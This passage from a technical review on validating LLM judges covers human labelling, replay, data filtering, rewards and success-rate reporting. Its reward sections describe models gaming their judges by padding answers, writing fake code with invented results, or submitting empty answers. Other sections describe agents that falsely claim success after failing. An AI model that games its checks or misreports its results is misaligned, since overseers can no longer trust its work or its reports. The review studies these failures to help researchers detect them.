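An accuracy of 89% doesn't show whether the errors are false successes or false failures. If they were all false successes, they would inflate the scores of weak agents most, because weak agents have more failures to misjudge. The results rule out a high rate of false successes in at least one case, since Qwen3.5 with the text description passed none of the 60 tasks that involved several apps. A judge that marked more than about 5% of failures as successes would probably have passed at least one of those attempts. However, this is evidence about only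 one weak agent, and failures are harder for the judge to recognise when an agent gets closer to finishing.

GPT-5.4 Mini was also one of the six agents, so it judged its own attempts. Labels for Opus's attempts alone can't show whether the judge was more lenient with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for LongDS-Bench, also judged its own answers, but annotators checked 90 answers from each model, so the judge's errors can be compared across models. To compare agents, 20 or 30 random labels for each would be more useful than 128 for one. They would be enough to detect a large difference in how the judge treats the agents, but not a small one.

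#### Keeping test labels separate

Arawjo notes that systems for building judges rarely keep the labels used to improve a judge apart from those used to test it. Even choosing the best of several finished prompts biases its measured error rates if the same labels are used for both steps. If ten prompts were all 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best would score about 88% on 50 labels by luck alone. The error rates estimated from those labels would be too low, so the correction would be too small.

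A simple approach is to set aside a random part of the labels at the start and use it only after choosing the prompt, the judge model and the threshold. If the results are bad and the developer changes the prompt in response, those labels become tuning data, and the developer needs new labels to measure the new prompt's errors.

### When people disagree or change their minds

The correction formula treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling their differences, but the experts who labelled web agents' attempts agreed on success only 89% of the time. Two people would agree about that often if each was independently wrong in 6% of cases.

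Even a lower error rate in the human labels can make a good judge look poor. Suppose the true success rate is 21%, the judge is perfect, and the human labels are wrong 5% of the time at random. About 17% of the attempts labelled as successes would really be failures, because failures far outnumber successes. The judge would correctly reject these, so its measured sensitivity would be only 83%. Correcting for the judge's apparent errors would then change the success rate from the true 21% to 24%, the share of attempts that humans labelled as successes.

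More labels of the same quality would make this wrong answer more precise. It is better for two people to label at least some of the attempts independently, then discuss their disagreements with the full record in front of them. The annotators for LongDS-Bench each labelled a separate set of 150 answers, so some of the 31 disagreements with the judge may have been human mistakes. If some cases remain disputed after discussion, the developer can calculate the success rate twice, counting them all as successes and then all as failures. If the two results differ widely, the developer needs to improve the definition of success before improving the judge.

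People's criteria can also shift as they grade, as Shankar and colleagues described in 2024. For example, someone labelling agents' attempts to cancel an order might at first pass every agent that cancels the right order. Then an agent cancels the right order but also sends the seller an angry message. If the labeller decides that such side effects count as failure, the earlier labels follow a different standard from the later ones. Error rates calculated from the whole set would mix the two standards, and the judging prompt may match neither.

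Labellers can limit this by labelling a small batch first, discussing it, and writing down what success requires before they start on the validation set. Presenting the attempts in random order, with all the agents mixed together, prevents a shift from favouring whichever agent came last. At the end, the labellers can label some of their earliest cases again without seeing the original labels. If many labels change, they need to revise the written definition and relabel the whole set. The developer also needs to revise the judging prompt to match and run the judge again before calculating its error rates.

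## Which uses tolerate an unvalidated judge

Validating a judge can take hundreds of labels, but some uses of its verdicts need far fewer. The number depends on what happens after the judge makes a mistake.

| Use of the verdicts | What a false success does | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what a learning agent replays | The agent trains more often on an unhelpful clip | The reward still comes from the simulator |
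| Filtering training data | The model imitates a failed attempt | It is one example among many |
| Reward in training | The model learns to repeat whatever fooled the judge | Very little |
| Reporting a success rate | The rate is too high | Nothing, unless someone labels attempts |

### Choosing what to replay

An agent that learns by replay stores its past steps and trains on small batches drawn from them. In uniform replay, every stored step has the same chance of being drawn. Sharony and colleagues let the judge influence only part of each batch. The chance of drawing step i is:

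q(i) = λ × q_judge(i) + (1 − λ) / N

Here N is the number of stored steps, and q_judge gives more weight to steps from clips that the judge passed. The share λ rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of training, so a step that the judge wrongly rejected keeps at least half its normal chance of being replayed. In Scene task 5, after 250,000 steps of training, agents had replayed steps from passed clips 1.41 times as often as uniform replay would, and steps from rejected clips 0.91 times as often.

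The verdicts also don't affect the reward. If the judge passes a clip in which the agent only opens the door, the agent trains on that clip more often, but the simulator still doesn't give it the reward for reaching the goal.

Sharony and colleagues corrupted the verdicts on the largest DoorKey grid to find out how many errors this method can tolerate. A program changed each Yes to No with a fixed probability and changed the same number of randomly chosen No verdicts to Yes. They trained five agents at each level of corruption.

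| Share of Yes verdicts swapped | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.96 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.44 |
| Uniform replay, for comparison | 0.20 |

The results at 50% and 75% have standard errors of 0.24 and 0.20, so they may be no better than uniform replay. At these levels the program also couldn't always find enough No verdicts to swap, which left fewer Yes verdicts overall.

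Agents that replayed only judged clips from the start never learned the task. When λ rose gradually from 0 to 1, agents reached a success rate of 1.00 and learned slightly faster than with a maximum of 0.5. On this task, uniform sampling seems to matter most at the beginning, before the agent has much useful experience.

#### Random errors and bad prompts

The corruption test is weak evidence for using an unchecked generated prompt. When a program randomly swaps a quarter of the Yes verdicts, the other three-quarters still mark clips the judge chose, and the errors are spread over all kinds of behaviour. But a bad criterion in a prompt causes the same error every time, so the agent keeps replaying the same unhelpful behaviour.

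The handwritten prompt's errors were also unusually harmless. The agent had reached a milestone in 137 of the false successes and made some other progress in 29, while only 19 showed neither. A generated prompt's errors could easily be less useful.

Two other results come from changing the judge itself. With the threshold lowered to 0.40, where the judge passes about two-thirds of failures, the average success rate fell to 0.53 over three runs. With Paraphrase A of the prompt and no threshold, the rate averaged 0.84 over five runs, compared with 1.00 over three runs with the original wording.

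The closest comparison to a bad prompt is an experiment in which Sharony and colleagues changed the pictures that the judge saw, but not the game or the agent's own observations. In one version, objects had misleading pictures, such as a key that looked like lava or a door that looked like a box. In another, abstract patterns replaced every object.

Both versions slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. With the abstract patterns, agents did about as well as agents that had no judge and chose their experience based on how wrong their own reward predictions had been. The misleading pictures also removed much of the judge's benefit. Systematic errors can therefore eliminate everything an agent gains from the judge, even with the safeguards in place.

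This still isn't a direct test of a bad prompt, because the judge was asked a reasonable question about bad pictures. Sharony and colleagues didn't try a bad question with good pictures, such as a prompt that accepts a steady walk in humanoid-run. The method does limit the harm from a prompt that makes the judge give every clip the same answer, whether Yes or No. Identical verdicts can't rank one clip above another, so the agent learns roughly as it would without a judge.

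A developer can therefore reasonably try an unvalidated generated prompt for replay. If the prompt is bad, training will probably gain nothing from the judge and run about 12% slower per step. To check whether the prompt helped, the developer can also train a few agents without the judge and compare success rates in the simulator.

### Filtering training data

In filtering, the judge selects the attempts a model will learn to imitate. Its errors either remove good examples from the training data or add bad ones. They can't grow during training, because the judging is finished before training starts.

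To measure how much their filter helped, Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and tested it on 381 WebArena tasks.

| Training data | Trajectories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0% |
| All attempts, without a judge | 2,999 | 37.0% |
| Some of the attempts that the judge passed | 715 | 37.0% |
| All attempts that the judge passed | 2,322 | 41.5% |

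The filter was useful, since training on 715 attempts that passed it improved the model as much as training on 2,999 unfiltered ones. But the unfiltered data produced more than half of the total gain, so training on attempts that a judge chose at random would probably also have improved the model.

This tolerance depends on how often the agent that produced the attempts succeeds. Here the judge passed 77% of the attempts. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 77% of an agent's attempts really succeed, about 6% of those that pass the filter are failures. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 20% of its attempts, about 47% of those that pass are failures, and the filter may be of little use.

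Lù and Reddy had no human labels, so nobody knows how many errors their model tolerated. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) checked its filter, GLM-5.2, only against a second model. GLM-5.2 passed 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories and, on a sample of 100, agreed with GPT-6 Sol 91% of the time. This suggests that the choice between the two models made little difference, but both used the same criteria, so a mistake in the criteria could affect both.

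Filtering is riskier when the judge's mistakes favour a particular behaviour. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attempts succeed and 144 of the 400 failures end with a false claim of success, the share Advani found in customer-service agents. A judge that accepts every claim of success would pass 744 attempts. Filtering would then raise the share of false claims in the training data from 14% to 19% and remove every honest admission of failure. A model trained on this data could learn to claim success even when it fails.

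Generated rubrics can also select the best of several answers. Li and colleagues, who built the RubricHub collection of rubrics, trained a model on the highest-scoring answer to each question. Choosing from 12 candidates instead of using one raised the model's HealthBench score from 43.6 to 48.8. Filtering with generated criteria can therefore help even when some verdicts are wrong. When the filter selects an agent's attempts at tasks, reading a few dozen that passed should be enough to find a common kind of false success before it gets into the training data.

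### Using verdicts as the reward

When the judge's verdict is the reward, training makes the model more likely to repeat anything that got a Yes. A judging error that was rare at first can become common if the model learns to cause it.

#### Errors the model can and can't exploit

Random errors are the less dangerous kind. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write the average reward as:

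average reward = f + J × r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is the judge's false-success rate, and J is Youden's J, as in the correction formula. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question. Since f is the same for every answer, it cancels out, and J only shrinks the difference between correct and wrong answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the tolerance varies between models.

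Systematic errors can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, starting with a perfect checker and introducing one flaw at a time.

| Flaw in the checker | Effect on the model's true success rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
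| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because a model can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, whereas to include "python", models began to write imitation code followed by an invented result. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and the collapse could happen even when that rate was very low. A small validation set labelled before training would therefore be poor protection.

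Accepting nearly right answers is the flaw that most resembles a vague judging prompt. With this flaw, almost every answer passed after about 50 training steps, so the models had little left to learn from. An agent rewarded by a DoorKey judge that counts an open door as success would probably also stop improving once it could open the door reliably.

Models also learn to exploit judge errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to produce little except "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

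Other errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the reward but hardly changed the model's accuracy on better tests, because the model didn't learn to exploit the faults. It is hard to predict which errors a model will exploit.

#### Satisfying a rubric with worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using the model-written rubrics from RubricHub. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a criterion as wrongly credited if three stronger models all rejected it.

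| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive verdicts before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New credits that were wrong | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Rose to 0.316 by the end |

The stronger judge prevented most of the damage from misapplied criteria, but it couldn't correct the criteria themselves. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

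About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore raise its score by adding more material, even if some of it was wrong.

This imbalance is hard to fix by adding penalties. Li and colleagues found that training with negative criteria lowered their model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. They left the penalties out, which gave the model less reason to avoid padding its answers.

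*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in clinical consultations. After training, the model scored higher on the rubric and wrote four times as much. Without the rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and another in nearly all. For dialogue and writing, however, both judges preferred the trained model.

Generated rubrics can still be a useful reward. Li and colleagues used them to raise a base model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2, and even rubrics written by a single model with simple instructions raised it to 60.9. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things, so it could easily miss the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Their evidence is also limited because it comes from other models' judgments and a single training run for each setup.

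Direct evidence about agents is scarce. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained language-model agents and measured the effect of a faulty judge. In RM-VLM, robot-arm agents that received one verdict on the whole task never learned the task, but the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of the judge's errors.

A developer who uses a judge as the reward should keep checking it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the scores suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* also leaves out criteria at random, which makes any single rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

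A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. People therefore need to read some of the model's recent attempts and decide, without the rubric, whether they are good. An unvalidated generated prompt is more dangerous here than in the other three uses, because training can turn a small omission into the model's usual behaviour.

### Reporting a success rate

A wrong verdict in a report misleads readers about the agent, though it leaves the agent itself unchanged. An unvalidated judge can't support a claim such as "this agent succeeds 30% of the time". The correction formula needs labels, so it can't be used with a judge that nobody has checked.

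A judge can identify the better of two agents without labels if its error rates are the same for both and J is above zero. Under these conditions, the errors shrink the measured gap but don't reverse it, so the better agent still scores higher given enough attempts.

Now suppose that the judge has the same sensitivity, s, for both agents but different false-success rates, f_A and f_B. If A is the better agent and the true success rates are θ_A and θ_B, the judge ranks them correctly only when:

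f_B − f_A < (θ_A − θ_B) × (s − f_A) / (1 − θ_B)

For example, let B's true success rate be 30%, the sensitivity 90% and A's false-success rate 10%.

| A's true lead | Extra false-success rate for B that hides the lead |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 points | 11.4 points |
| 20 points | 22.9 points |

Differences this large are plausible, because the DoorKey judge's false-success rate was 4% or 29% depending on whether the agent had reached a milestone. If worse agents fail in more convincing ways, even a 20-point lead could disappear in the judge's scores.

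An agent's style can have the same effect. Advani compared agents that described their work as successful with agents that admitted failure. Three judges gave the first group failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower on average, whatever the real outcome.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes, 40% of failures that come with a false claim of success, and 10% of other failures. GPT-5.2 made such claims in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, so the judge would pass about 14% of GPT-5.2's failures and 34% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. If GPT-5.2 succeeded 48% of the time and Qwen3-Max-Thinking only 30%, the judge would report a success rate of about 50% for both.

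Whether a faulty generated prompt's errors cancel out also depends on the agents being compared. If the prompt makes the judge pass every attempt at a task, both agents get full credit for it, which shrinks the gap between them but can't reverse it. If the prompt accepts near misses, it favours the agent that produces more of them. With the generated locomotion prompt, an agent that walks steadily could score as well on humanoid-run as one that runs.

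Even when a judge ranks two agents correctly, it can hide most of the lead if its errors affect one agent more than the other. In AGENTREWARDBENCH, GPT-4o's verdicts reduced the GPT-4o agent's lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 9.0 points to 3.6. With the same errors, a smaller true lead could have disappeared.

A comparison of two agents without labels is most credible when the gap between their scores is large and they fail in similar ways, as two versions of the same agent might. A developer can check whether the failures are similar by reading some from each agent. Giving both agents the same tasks and prompts also removes one source of unequal judging errors.

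The comparison is least credible when the judge was also used to train one of the agents. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak judge, that judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, although the stronger judges' scores had already peaked. A developer who relied on the training judge would have reported steady improvement and chosen a worse version of the model.
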